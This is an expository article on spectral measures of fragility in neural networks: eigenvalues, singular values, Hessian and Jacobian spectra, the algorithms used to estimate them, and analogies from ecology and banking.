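# Spectral stress as a measure of fragility in neural networks and other learned systems

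## What spectral stress means and the mathematics it needs

Spectral stress measures how close a neural network, or another system that learns from data, is to failing. It is calculated from the spectrum of a matrix, which is the set of its eigenvalues or singular values. These numbers describe how much the matrix stretches or shrinks the vectors it acts on. In a neural network, the matrix can hold the weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the derivatives of the outputs, the curvature of the training loss (the error score that training reduces), or the activations (the intermediate values computed for each input). Researchers have linked these spectra to training runs that diverge, internal representations that collapse onto a few directions, and outputs that change sharply when an input changes slightly.

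The phrase itself has no agreed definition in machine learning. The working definition is a ratio, load divided by limit:

$$\text{spectral stress} = \frac{q}{q^*}$$

Here $q$ is the current value of a spectral quantity and $q^*$ is the value at which theory predicts failure, so a stress of 1 marks the limit. Many useful spectral quantities may fall or rise before a failure, but no derivation gives the level at which trouble starts, so we have to fit an alarm level to past cases. We call these quantities spectral indicators. A stress carries over to a new system as long as the assumptions behind its limit still hold, whereas an indicator's alarm level may need refitting.

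"Spectral" can also refer to Fourier frequencies, which causes confusion. In signal processing, a spectrum is a breakdown into these frequencies. In an image, low frequencies represent slow variation and high frequencies represent fine detail. *Feature-Spectral Fragility in Segmentation* (Kashyap, 2026) uses the word in this sense. Kashyap removed the high frequencies from the internal features of networks that outline polyps and skin lesions in medical images. One network's overlap score with the correct outlines fell from 0.960 to zero on the polyp images, but by only 9.4% on the skin images. This is a finding about fragility, but it doesn't involve eigenvalues or singular values.

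### Fragility as the ease of failing

Margalef, Mayoral and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Fragility*, define fragility as the ease with which an object fails, and intend the definition to cover bridges, banks and states. Stress $s$ is the force on the object, and damage $d = f(s)$ is its effect. Failure occurs when damage reaches a set level $d^*$. If damage always rises with stress, the function has an inverse, and the least stress that causes failure is the critical stress $s^* = f^{-1}(d^*)$. In their illustration, one object fails at a stress of 3 and another at 7, so the first is more fragile. The working definition of spectral stress is the present stress divided by the critical stress, $s/s^*$. At a stress of 2.1, this ratio is 0.7 for the first object and 0.3 for the second.

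Computing such a ratio requires first defining failure, a step that Margalef and colleagues consider essential to any assessment. The kind of disturbance also matters, because a network may tolerate noise in its images and still lose its abilities after a small edit to its weights. Fragility therefore means how little disturbance of a stated kind is enough to cause a stated failure.

The critical-stress approach also assumes that the same load always has the same effect. When the effect varies, Margalef and colleagues use probabilities, which can change how the objects rank. In their invented example, an earthquake brings down a building with probability 0.6 in Spain and 0.3 in Japan, but the probability of an earthquake is 0.05 in Spain and 0.2 in Japan. The overall probability of collapse is then 0.03 in Spain and 0.06 in Japan. A ratio of load to limit doesn't measure how often heavy loads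 arrive. Limkumnerd (2026) points out in *Same worst case, different risk* that the smallest damaging disturbance likewise doesn't determine how likely failure is under random disturbances.

Pravin, Martino and colleagues (2023), in *Fragility, Robustness and Antifragility in Deep Learning*, apply this vocabulary to neural networks and treat stress as something the experimenter does to the network. Internal stress means deleting weights in graded steps, and external stress means an adversarial attack, a small change to the input computed to raise the network's error. At each level of stress they subtract a baseline from the network's accuracy, then sum the differences over all levels. Parameters count as fragile if the total is below $-\varepsilon$, robust if it is within $\pm\varepsilon$, and antifragile if it is above $\varepsilon$. When weights are deleted, the baseline falls in proportion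 to the share removed, so a layer is fragile if it loses accuracy faster than it loses weights.

This procedure measures fragility by damaging the network and observing the result. A spectral measure is an attempt to predict that result from a matrix, without running the network at every dose of damage.

### Eigenvalues, singular values and the two sizes of a matrix

Let a square matrix $A$ act on a vector $x$, which might stand for a small disturbance to a system's state. An eigenvector $v$ is a direction that $A$ only rescales, and the eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the factor:

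$$Av = \lambda v$$

After $k$ applications the factor is $\lambda^k$. The spectral radius is the largest eigenvalue in absolute value,

$$\rho(A) = \max_i |\lambda_i|,$$

and it sets growth or decay over many applications. If a disturbance evolves as $x_{t+1} = Ax_t$, a spectral radius below 1 means that every disturbance eventually dies out. Above 1, almost every disturbance ends up growing. For systems that change continuously, with $dx/dt = Ax$, the matching condition is that every eigenvalue has a negative real part.

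Singular values describe one application, and matrices of any shape have them. They are the square roots of the eigenvalues of $A^\top A$. The largest is the spectral norm,

$$\|A\|_2 = \sigma_{\max}(A) = \max_{x \neq 0} \frac{\|Ax\|}{\|x\|},$$

the most that $A$ can stretch any vector in one go. With a spectral norm of 3, no disturbance comes out more than three times as long as it went in, and at least one direction reaches exactly three.

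The spectral radius of a matrix never exceeds its spectral norm. The two are equal for every normal matrix, including every real symmetric one. A real matrix $A$ is normal if $A^\top A = AA^\top$, and its eigenvectors can then be chosen to be orthogonal. For a non-normal matrix, the spectral norm can be much larger than the spectral radius.

### Spectral limits in ecology and banking

Ecologists were using a spectrum to measure fragility half a century ago. In 1972 Robert May asked whether a large ecosystem with random interactions would be stable, and Caravelli (2025), in *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems*, sets out the argument. There are $S$ species. Any two interact with probability $C$, and the strengths of the interactions have mean zero and standard deviation $\tau$. Each species also damps its own fluctuations at a rate $d$, which puts $-d$ on the diagonal of the interaction matrix.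 For large $S$ the eigenvalues fill a disk in the complex plane, centred on $-d$, with radius $\tau\sqrt{SC}$. The system is stable as long as the whole disk lies to the left of zero:

$$\tau\sqrt{SC} < d$$

Dividing the left side by the right gives a spectral stress, exactly as the working definition has it. Suppose $\tau = 0.2$, $C = 0.1$ and $d = 1$. A system of 100 species then has a stress of 0.63. Increasing the number of species to 250 raises the stress to 1 because there are more interactions, even though no single interaction is stronger.

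The weak point in May's formula is its assumption of randomness, because real food webs have structure. Caravelli reports later work by Stefano Allesina and Si Tang in which predator–prey networks were far more stable than May's random case, while networks of mutual benefit were much less stable. May's formula gives the same load in each case, although the true limit differs. A limit taken from random matrices has the same problem when applied to a trained network, which is far from random.

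Markose, Giansante and colleagues (2021) built a comparable measure for financial contagion in *Early warning of systemic risk in global banking*. Their matrix has a row and a column for each national banking system. Each off-diagonal entry is the net amount that one system owes another, divided by the creditor's capital. The diagonal entries account for the share of losses that each system's permitted capital buffer cannot absorb. Multiplying a vector of losses by this matrix gives the losses in the next round, so the largest eigenvalue determines whether contagion fades or spreads. The limit is 1, which they compare to the reproduction number of an epidemic. At an eigenvalue of 1.09, losses grow by 9% a round. The eigenvalue can serve as a stress without further division because capital is already in the denominator.

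They computed the eigenvalue from quarterly figures for 18 banking systems up to the end of 2014. It peaked in the first quarter of 2007, before the financial crisis. Two rival measures based on market prices peaked in the third quarter, during the crisis, and another gave no statistically significant warning until the second quarter of 2008. This is a good result, though the sample contains only one global crisis. The eigenvalue also indicated considerable instability through the rest of the period, including late 2014, so it seems better suited to measuring exposure to a crisis than to predicting when one will happen.

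Not every spectral measure of a network comes with a limit. In *The Many Faces of Resilience*, Lewis uses the spectral radius of a connection matrix, which has a 1 wherever two parts of an infrastructure network are linked, to capture how densely connected the network and its hubs are. Lewis compares two networks with the same number of nodes and links, a random one with a spectral radius of 4.75 and one built around a hub with a spectral radius of 6.48. The hub network is more fragile when the hub is attacked, and slightly more fragile when a single link fails, with a worst overload of 185% against 175%. But it does better on a test of whether losing a node or link cuts the network into islands, and far better when links have spare capacity. The spectral radius here is an indicator, and whether a higher value suggests more or less fragility depends on the kind of failure.

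### A matrix that grows before it decays

Both May's condition and the banking index judge a system by its eigenvalues, and eigenvalues govern the long run. What happens on the way there can be quite different. Take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 5 \\ 0 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both eigenvalues are 0.9, so the spectral radius is 0.9 and every disturbance must die out in the end. The spectral norm is about 5.16. The powers of $A$ have a simple form,

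$$A^k = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9^k & 5k \cdot 0.9^{k-1} \\ 0 & 0.9^k \end{pmatrix},$$

and the top-right entry contains a contest between $k$, which grows, and $0.9^{k-1}$, which shrinks. For a while $k$ wins.

| Step $k$ | Top-right entry of $A^k$ | $0.9^k$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 16.4 | 0.59 |
| 9 | 19.4 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 19.4 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 13.5 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 1.4 | 0.005 |

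The right-hand column shows what one would expect from the spectral radius alone, and a matrix with 0.9 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere behaves exactly this way. Under $A$, a disturbance that starts in the second coordinate grows more than nineteenfold, and its first component doesn't drop below the disturbance's starting size until step 55. A disturbance that starts in the first coordinate shrinks from the beginning.

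Suppose now that the system fails once a disturbance reaches ten times its original size. Dividing the spectral radius by its limit of 1 gives a stress of 0.9, apparently safe, and yet the system fails at step 3. The spectral norm does reveal the danger of growth in one step, but it is a poor guide to many steps: raising 5.16 to the ninth power gives a ceiling of about 2.6 million, against a true peak of 19.4. One number is far too calm and the other far too alarmed. What the question needs is the peak of $\|A^k\|_2$ itself, or a bound made for the purpose. Caravelli gives one, the Kreiss constant,

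$$\mathcal{K}(A) = \sup_{|z|>1} (|z|-1)\,\|(zI-A)^{-1}\|_2,$$

in which $I$ is the identity matrix and $z$ ranges over complex numbers outside the unit circle. For an $n \times n$ matrix the peak lies between $\mathcal{K}(A)$ and $e\,n\,\mathcal{K}(A)$. Here the constant is about 12.5, so the bounds are 12.5 and 68. That is loose, but it is the right order of magnitude.

Non-normal matrices are also fragile because small changes to their entries can move their eigenvalues a long way. Changing the zero in $A$ to 0.002 moves the eigenvalues to $0.9 \pm \sqrt{5 \times 0.002}$, which is 0.8 and 1.0, and brings the system to the limit of stability. A diagonal matrix with the same eigenvalues as the original $A$ needs a change of at least 0.1 to reach that limit, so two systems with the same stress of 0.9 can differ by a factor of fifty in the size of the change that destabilizes them. Because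 of this difference, Caravelli recommends refining May's theorem with the pseudospectrum, the set of all eigenvalues that a matrix can acquire through changes of size less than $\epsilon$.

This sort of growth has appeared in neural network training. *Non-normal spectral signatures of instability in neural network training dynamics* (2026) studies a run of gradient descent with momentum, a method in which each update to the weights carries over part of the previous one. The loss spiked nine times between steps 15 and 95 and then settled. The condition number of the eigenvectors differed by roughly a factor of ten between the unstable and calm phases, while the spectral radius differed little. If the columns of $V$ are the eigenvectors, the condition number is $\kappa(V) = \|V\|_2\|V^{-1}\|_2$; it can be as low as 1 for a normal matrix and grows without bound as the eigenvectors line up with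 each other. A standard curvature limit had already given a yes-or-no warning at about step 10, so the condition number was mainly useful as a graded measure of severity.

### The matrices of a trained network

For a network that maps an input $x$ to outputs $f(x)$, the Jacobian is the matrix of first derivatives, $J_{ij} = \partial f_i / \partial x_j$. A small disturbance $\delta$ to the input changes the output by

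$$f(x+\delta) - f(x) \approx J\delta,$$

so the spectral norm of $J$ is the greatest amplification that a small disturbance can undergo at that input. In a plain layered network the Jacobian is a product of weight matrices, interleaved with diagonal matrices that hold the slopes of the activation functions. Multiplying the spectral norms of all the factors gives an upper bound, often a loose one, because the direction that one layer stretches most need not be the direction that the next layer stretches most. If a system feeds its own state back in, the relevant Jacobian holds derivatives of the next state with respect to the present one. It is square and usually non-normal, and both its spectral radius and its transient growth matter.

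The Hessian belongs to disturbances of the weights. It holds the second derivatives of the training loss $L$ with respect to the weights $\theta$, $H_{ij} = \partial^2 L / \partial\theta_i \partial\theta_j$, and near a minimum, where the slope is zero,

$$L(\theta+\delta) - L(\theta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta.$$

The Hessian's largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness, and the loss rises fastest when the weights move along the matching eigenvector. Sharpness also limits the step size that plain gradient descent can take without diverging. The Hessian is symmetric, so on its own it does not have the problem shown in the worked example. The problem can return when training uses momentum, because the matrix that carries one training step to the next is then no longer symmetric.

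Many networks output a probability distribution $p(y \mid x)$, over words or image classes for instance, and for them the Fisher information matrix is often more natural. For disturbances of the input it is

$$F(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(y \mid x)}\left[\nabla_x \log p(y \mid x)\, \nabla_x \log p(y \mid x)^\top\right],$$

and replacing $\nabla_x$ with $\nabla_\theta$ gives the version for weights. A small disturbance moves the output distribution by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top F\delta$ in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. The largest eigenvalue of $F$ therefore gives the worst case.

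The Jacobian and the Fisher matrix can give different pictures of how sensitive a model is. Suppose a yes-or-no classifier turns a score $w^\top x$ into a probability $p$ with the logistic function. The Jacobian of the score has spectral norm $\|w\|$ at every input. The largest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix is $p(1-p)\|w\|^2$, which is $0.25\|w\|^2$ when $p = 0.5$ and about $0.01\|w\|^2$ when $p = 0.99$. The classifier is therefore about 25 times less sensitive by the Fisher measure when it is 99% sure, although the same change in input moves its score by the same amount. The score is the better guide for larger disturbances that could push the input across the decision boundary, because the Fisher matrix describes only the effect of very small changes.

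### Counting the directions in use

The largest eigenvalue or singular value describes one direction. Other measures summarise how many directions carry real weight. For a matrix $A$ with singular values $\sigma_i$, the stable rank is

$$\text{srank}(A) = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_{\max}^2}.$$

If $A$ acts on $n$ dimensions, the average squared amplification of a disturbance in a random direction is $\text{srank}(A)/n$ times the worst-case squared amplification. With a stable rank of 10 in 1,000 dimensions, that is 1% of the worst case. Such a matrix looks harmless under random noise but can still be vulnerable to an attacker who knows which direction it amplifies most.

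For activations the usual starting point is the covariance matrix, whose eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ give the variance along each of its principal directions. The participation ratio turns them into a count:

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Eigenvalues of (1, 1, 1, 1) give a participation ratio of 4, since all four directions contribute equally. Eigenvalues of (97, 1, 1, 1) give $10{,}000/9{,}412$, or about 1.06, although the ordinary rank is 4 in both cases. A representation with a participation ratio near 1 distinguishes inputs almost entirely along one line, so a disturbance along that line can corrupt most of what it encodes.

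Effective rank, in its common form, uses entropy. One divides each singular value by their sum to get shares $p_i$, and then computes

$$\text{erank} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\right).$$

Equal singular values again give an effective rank of 4. In the lopsided example, the singular values of the centred activations are proportional to the square roots of 97, 1, 1 and 1, which gives an effective rank of about 2.2. The stable rank of the same activations is lower, at 1.03, because the entropy formula gives more weight to directions with small singular values. Applying the entropy formula to the covariance eigenvalues instead of the singular values gives about 1.2, so a reported "effective rank" means little without its formula. All of these counts are indicators, and no general theory fixes the value at which a network stops working.

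### An attempt at a single number

With so many matrices and summaries available, it is tempting to fold them into one score. Katende (2026), in *A Unified Matrix-Spectral Framework for Stability and Interpretability in Deep Learning*, proposes a Global Matrix Stability Index. It is the largest value, over all inputs and labels the data can produce, of the maximum of four quantities:

- the spectral norm of the Jacobian with respect to the input
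- the spectral norm of the Jacobian with respect to the weights
- the square root of the largest eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that records how far a training step on one example shifts the output on another
- the square root of the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian for a single example.

A low index does guarantee that all four quantities are low, so it works as what Katende calls a conservative summary. But it has real problems as a measure of fragility. The four quantities have different units, so rescaling the inputs may change which one determines the index. For example, rescaling image pixels from the range 0–255 to the range 0–1 multiplies the input Jacobian by 255 without changing the network's behaviour. The kernel term tends to grow with the number of examples in the sample, and for any example in that sample it is at least as large as the weight-Jacobian term,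 which then adds nothing. No stated failure follows at any value of the index, so it is an indicator rather than a stress. Margalef and colleagues similarly complain that a two-point gap between countries on a composite index of state fragility has no clear practical meaning.

Katende's experiments on image classifiers suggest how much information a summary of the spectrum can leave out. They measured spectral entropy (the logarithm of the effective rank) and the stability of attributions, which are maps of the pixels that most influenced an output. Across individual images, entropy correlated only weakly with unstable attributions. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, training with a mild spectral penalty cut the shift in attributions under small disturbances from 220 to 51 on Katende's distance scale, while average entropy went from 3.101 to 3.102. Katende puts the improvement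 down to the suppression of a few extreme singular directions, which barely changes an average over the whole spectrum.

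## Choosing a matrix and computing its spectrum

No single matrix covers every way a network can fail, so the right matrix depends on the failure one wants to predict. In the table, $\eta$ is the training step size and $\beta_1$ is the momentum setting of Adam, an optimiser that gives each weight its own step size. The symbol $m$ is the gap between the top two output scores, $r$ is the length of the change to the input or the weights, and $\Delta$ is the largest tolerable rise in the loss.

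| Failure | Matrix | Spectral quantity | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent diverges | Hessian | Largest eigenvalue | Derived: $2/\eta$ |
| Adam diverges | Preconditioned Hessian | Largest eigenvalue | Derived: $\frac{2}{\eta}\cdot\frac{1+\beta_1}{1-\beta_1}$ |
| Attention scores blow up | Product of query and key weights | Spectral norm | Fitted |
| Representations collapse | Covariance of activations | Effective rank | Fitted |
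| A finished model performs poorly on new data | Weight matrices | Shape of the spectrum | Fitted |
| An answer is wrong | Activations behind that answer | Spread of the eigenvalues | Fitted |
| A small input change flips the output | Jacobian of the scores with respect to the input | Spectral norm | Derived for small changes: $m/(\sqrt{2}\,r)$ |
| Feedback runs away | Jacobian from one state to the next | Spectral radius | Derived for the long run: 1 |
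| A later weight change destroys an ability | Hessian on the old task | Largest eigenvalue | Derived for small changes: $2\Delta/r^2$ |

The stability limit in the Adam row applies to the largest eigenvalue of $P^{-1/2}HP^{-1/2}$, where $H$ is the Hessian and $P$ is a diagonal matrix of the numbers by which Adam divides each weight's gradient. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) derive this limit in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and no weight decay, it is $38/\eta$, nineteen times the limit for gradient descent. Because both the limit and the matrix differ, dividing the plain Hessian's largest eigenvalue by $2/\eta$ reveals little about whether an Adam run is stable.

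### Multiplying by a matrix without building it

The Hessian of a model with 150 million weights has $2.25 \times 10^{16}$ entries, which would take up about 90 petabytes in single precision. Fortunately, the methods for finding its spectrum only need its product with a vector. Pearlmutter (1993), in *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian*, observed that this product is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move along $v$:

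$$Hv = \frac{d}{dr}\nabla L(\theta + rv)\Big|_{r=0}$$

Differentiating each line of the gradient calculation with respect to $r$ gives the exact product and takes about as much computation as one more gradient. A benchmark on ICLR Blogposts timed the whole calculation, including the gradient itself, on three networks. It took two to three times as long as a gradient in JAX, and four to five times as long for two transformers in PyTorch. The estimates below count each product as two to three gradients.

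For a Jacobian $J$, carrying derivatives along with the forward pass gives $Jv$, and backpropagation gives $J^\top u$. Setting $u = Jv$ gives $J^\top J v$, which takes roughly as much compute as two gradients. The methods below need only this product to find the singular values of $J$.

Exact Hessian products are harder to get from large language models because, as Kalra and colleagues point out, fast attention code typically lacks second derivatives. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, use a finite difference instead:

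$$Hv \approx \frac{\nabla L(\theta + \varepsilon v) - \nabla L(\theta - \varepsilon v)}{2\varepsilon}$$

This requires two ordinary gradient computations and works when the weights are split across many processors. The result is approximate, and its accuracy depends a good deal on $\varepsilon$.

### Finding the largest eigenvalue

Power iteration is the simplest method for a symmetric matrix $A$:

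1. Start from a random unit vector $v$.
2. Compute $Av$ and record the estimate $v^\top A v$.
3. Rescale $Av$ to length 1, make it the new $v$, and return to step 2.

Each round stretches the part of $v$ along the top eigenvector more than the rest, so $v$ turns towards that eigenvector. For example, $v$ could start at (1, 0) with the matrix whose rows are (2, 1) and (1, 2) and whose eigenvalues are 3 and 1.

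| Products used | Direction of $v$ | Estimate | Shortfall from 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | (2, 1) | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| 3 | (5, 4) | 2.976 | 0.024 |

The shortfall soon shrinks by a factor of nine per round, the square of the ratio between the two eigenvalues. Convergence is slower on real spectra. If the second eigenvalue is 99% of the first, cutting the shortfall tenfold takes about 115 products, which require as much compute as 230 to 345 gradients. The estimate cannot exceed the true largest eigenvalue, so stopping early makes a system look safer than it is. With a limit of 2.9, the second estimate above gives a stress of 0.97, while the true eigenvalue gives 1.03.

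Power iteration finds the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value, which may be negative. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) measured the spectra of a language model with 150 million non-embedding parameters. When they trained it on batches of 1,024 sequences, the most negative eigenvalues of the preconditioned Hessian were much larger in absolute value than the most positive ones. Power iteration would then return a negative number, to which the limit in the table doesn't apply. Replacing $Hv$ with $Hv + cv$, where $c$ is large enough to make every eigenvalue positive, and subtracting $c$ from the result gives the largest eigenvalue of $H$ instead.

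The Lanczos algorithm gets more out of the same products by keeping information from every round. Chen (2024), in *The Lanczos algorithm for matrix functions*, sets it out as follows, starting from a unit vector $q_0$ with $\beta_{-1} = 0$:

1. Compute $y = Aq_n - \beta_{n-1}q_{n-1}$.
2. Set $\alpha_n = q_n^\top y$ and $z = y - \alpha_n q_n$.
3. Optionally, remove from $z$ any remaining overlap with the earlier vectors.
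4. Set $\beta_n = \|z\|$ and $q_{n+1} = z/\beta_n$, then repeat.

After $k$ rounds, the $\alpha$'s go on the diagonal of a small $k \times k$ matrix $T$, and the $\beta$'s go just above and below it. The eigenvalues of $T$, called Ritz values, approximate those of $A$, starting with the ones at the two ends of the spectrum. In the worked example, two products give $T = A$, so the Ritz values are exactly 3 and 1. Lanczos uses one product per round, like power iteration, but usually needs far fewer rounds. It also finds both the most positive and the most negative eigenvalue.

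Lanczos requires a symmetric matrix. For the Jacobian of a feedback system, which is generally not symmetric, the Arnoldi algorithm can be used instead. It needs more memory because it must store all the earlier vectors to make each new one orthogonal to them. Its Ritz values can be used to estimate the spectral radius, but not the temporary growth that a non-normal matrix can produce.

Kalra and colleagues avoid computing eigenvalues by using a measure called critical sharpness. They take the optimiser's next update and double or halve its step size until they bracket the point where the loss starts to rise. They then narrow the bracket to find the critical step $\eta_c$, and report $2/\eta_c$. This takes five or six forward passes, about as much work as two or three gradients, and they applied it to a model with 7 billion parameters. If the loss is roughly quadratic, critical sharpness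 under gradient descent is a weighted average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, with more weight on directions where the gradient is large. It can therefore miss a direction of high curvature if the update barely moves along it. In their full-batch runs on small image classifiers, true sharpness climbed steadily, while critical sharpness stayed almost flat and then jumped to the limit, so a monitor based on it would give much less warning.

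### Estimating the whole spectrum

Two networks can have nearly the same largest eigenvalue and still behave differently. In *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019) built two networks that differed only in how they computed the statistics for batch normalisation, a step that rescales activations. Their largest eigenvalues were almost equal, but one network trained far more slowly.

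Stochastic Lanczos quadrature estimates the full distribution of eigenvalues:

1. Run $k$ rounds of Lanczos from a random vector.
2. Compute the eigenvalues and unit eigenvectors of $T$.
3. Give each eigenvalue a weight equal to the square of its eigenvector's first entry.
4. Replace each eigenvalue with a narrow bell curve of that weight, add up the curves, and average over several random starts.

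Ghorbani and colleagues used 90 rounds and tested the method on a network of 15,910 parameters, small enough to compute the spectrum exactly. With ten starts, the area between the estimated and exact curves was 0.0012, where the total area under each curve is 1. Ten starts of 90 rounds require 900 matrix-vector products, about as much computation as 1,800 to 2,700 gradients over the full dataset. For ResNet-18, a mid-sized image network, one start took about half as long as training the model.

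Meterez and colleagues give a rule of thumb that $k$ rounds of the method resolve eigenvalues down to about $\lambda_{\max}/k^2$. Ninety rounds therefore cover a range of about 8,000 to 1, and the 1,200 rounds that they ran cover more than a million to 1. They needed only one random start, but it meant passing 10 million tokens through the model 1,200 times, for a total of 12 billion tokens, four times as many as in the whole training run. That much computation may suit research, but it is too much for routine monitoring.

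When only the sum of the eigenvalues (the trace) matters, Hutchinson's estimator takes less computation. It averages $v^\top H v$ over many vectors $v$ whose entries are $+1$ or $-1$ at random. For the matrix in the worked example, each draw gives either 6 or 2, and the average tends to the true trace, 4. Each draw takes one matrix-vector product. Halving the typical error takes four times as many draws, so the number needed grows as $1/\epsilon^2$ for a relative error $\epsilon$. *Hutch++* (Meyer, Musco and colleagues, 2020) reduced this to $1/\epsilon$ for matrices without negative eigenvalues by calculating the trace of a low-rank approximation exactly and sampling only the remainder. Constants aside, an error of 1% then takes about 100 products instead of 10,000. Positive and negative eigenvalues can cancel in the trace, however, so a matrix with eigenvalues 100 and $-100$ has a trace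 of zero.

### Singular values of weight matrices

Weight matrices are already in memory, so their spectra cost no gradients at all. A full decomposition of one matrix is often affordable, but repeating it for every layer throughout training is expensive. Randomised singular value decomposition finds the largest few singular values of a matrix $W$ more cheaply:

1. Multiply $W$ by a thin random matrix $\Omega$, with about ten more columns than the number of singular values wanted.
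2. Find a matrix $Q$ whose orthonormal columns span the columns of $W\Omega$.
3. Compute the singular values of the small matrix $Q^\top W$.

For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and 20 random columns, the two large multiplications take about 0.7 billion scalar multiplications, less than a hundredth of the work of a full decomposition. The method works well when the top singular values are much larger than the rest. When the spectrum is nearly flat, the method underestimates them, and extra multiplications by $WW^\top$ before step 2 make the estimates more accurate. In *Make the Most of What You Have*, Epperly (2025) develops error estimates for this method by leaving out one random column at a time.

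### The spectrum of pure noise

A large singular value need not mean that a layer has learned anything, because random matrices have them too. The Marchenko–Pastur law describes what noise alone would produce. Let $X$ be a matrix of $n$ samples by $p$ features, with independent entries of mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and let $\gamma = p/n$. When $n$ and $p$ are large, the eigenvalues of $X^\top X/n$ fill the range between

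$$\lambda_\pm = \sigma^2\left(1 \pm \sqrt{\gamma}\right)^2,$$

with density

$$\rho(\lambda) = \frac{\sqrt{(\lambda_+ - \lambda)(\lambda - \lambda_-)}}{2\pi\gamma\sigma^2\lambda}.$$

Sampling noise spreads out the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix. With 1,000 samples of 500 independent features, each with variance 1, the true eigenvalues all equal 1, but the measured ones run from about 0.09 to 2.91. If the number of features $p$ exceeds the number of samples $n$, at least $p - n$ of the measured eigenvalues are zero. For an $n \times p$ weight matrix whose entries are independent with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the singular values lie approximately between $\sigma|\sqrt{n} - \sqrt{p}|$ and $\sigma(\sqrt{n} + \sqrt{p})$. A 4,096 × 1,024 matrix with $\sigma = 0.02$ gives a range of 0.64 to 1.92, so a singular value of 5 is an outlier, while one of 1.8 could easily be noise.

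Eigenvalues above the upper edge suggest structure, but some structure produces no eigenvalue there. With $\sigma = 1$, a direction whose true variance is $\ell$ separates from the noise only if $\ell > 1 + \sqrt{\gamma}$. Its eigenvalue is then $\ell\left(1 + \gamma/(\ell - 1)\right)$, which is larger than the true variance. At $\gamma = 0.5$ the threshold is 1.71, so a direction with variance 1.5 is not detected, while one with variance 3 produces an eigenvalue of 3.75.

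The law also assumes independent entries without extreme values. A practical check is to shuffle the entries of the weight matrix, which destroys its structure but keeps their values, and then recompute the spectrum. Trained weights often have heavier tails than the law allows, and some researchers judge models by fitting those tails.

### Bulk and outliers in trained networks

In early measurements of the Hessian, on networks with only thousands of parameters, most eigenvalues lay in a continuous bulk near zero and a few were isolated outliers, often about one for each class. *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (Papyan, 2020) reports the same pattern in an image network with 28 million parameters, which had about ten outliers on each of three ten-class datasets.

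To trace the cause, Papyan split the Hessian into two parts, $H = G + E$. The Gauss–Newton matrix $G$ is the curvature that remains if one treats the network's outputs as linear in its weights, and $E$ is the rest. Subtracting $G$ from the Hessian removed the outliers, and subtracting $E$ shrank the bulk. Within $G$, the large outliers came from differences between the average gradients of the classes, and the main bulk came from variation among examples within each class. An outlier in this setting is a sign that the network tells classes apart, so counting outliers is a poor way to detect fragility. The size of the largest outlier still matters in training because it limits the step size.

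A language model is also a classifier, with one class for each token in its vocabulary. Meterez and colleagues used a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, and with batches of 1 and 64 sequences, the spectrum changed shape at about rank 8,192. The eigenvectors above this break lay mostly in the layer that turns internal activations into token scores, which fits Papyan's explanation. With batches of 1,024 sequences, the break disappeared from the preconditioned spectrum, and extreme outliers of both signs appeared in another set of weights. The researchers suspect that these outliers come from neurons that almost never activate. The gradients for such neurons are nearly always zero, so Adam divides by a number close to zero.

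Below the break, the eigenvalues of the Gauss–Newton matrix fell off as a power law, roughly in inverse proportion to their rank. A spectrum like this has no sharp edge, so the Marchenko–Pastur limit cannot separate signal from noise.

Measurements now reach much larger models. *HessFormer* (2025) introduced software for running Lanczos across several processors in one machine, and used it on a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters. Granziol and Juarev extended the approach to several machines and estimated the spectrum of OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion parameters, finding very large negative eigenvalues on a standard text dataset. But they ran only ten rounds, which by the $1/k^2$ rule resolves eigenvalues no smaller than a hundredth of the largest, so we can learn about the extremes from their estimate but almost nothing about the bulk.

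They also tested a popular shortcut that treats each layer's curvature separately and ignores interactions between layers. On a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, the shortcut's products with random vectors had an average relative error of 0.94, hardly better than the error of 1 from guessing zero. On a 1.3-billion-parameter coding model the error was 1.21, although rounding may account for part of it because the products were so small.

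### Errors that change the answer

**Mini-batches.** Sharpness measured on one small batch tends to overstate full-data sharpness, because the largest eigenvalue of an average matrix is never greater than the average of the largest eigenvalues. Suppose one batch has curvature 10 along the first weight and none along the second, and another batch has the reverse. Each batch has a sharpness of 10, but the average of their two matrices has a sharpness of 5. The full-data figure is not always the right one to use, though, because variation between small batches can make training diverge even when the average curvature is within its limit.

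For language models, moderate samples seem enough to estimate the average. Meterez and colleagues saw no significant difference between 10 million and 100 million tokens, and Granziol and Juarev saw little change when they used 30 times as much data on a 160-million-parameter model. The source of the data can matter more. In Papyan's image network, the training and test Hessians differed clearly in magnitude.

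**Few samples in many dimensions.** Suppose activations vary equally in all 4,096 directions, with variance 1, and we estimate their covariance from 1,024 independent samples. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, the largest estimated eigenvalue is near 9 instead of 1, and at least three quarters of the eigenvalues are exactly zero. The participation ratio falls from 4,096 to about 819, so a healthy representation looks collapsed. Tokens from the same text are correlated, which reduces the effective sample size further.

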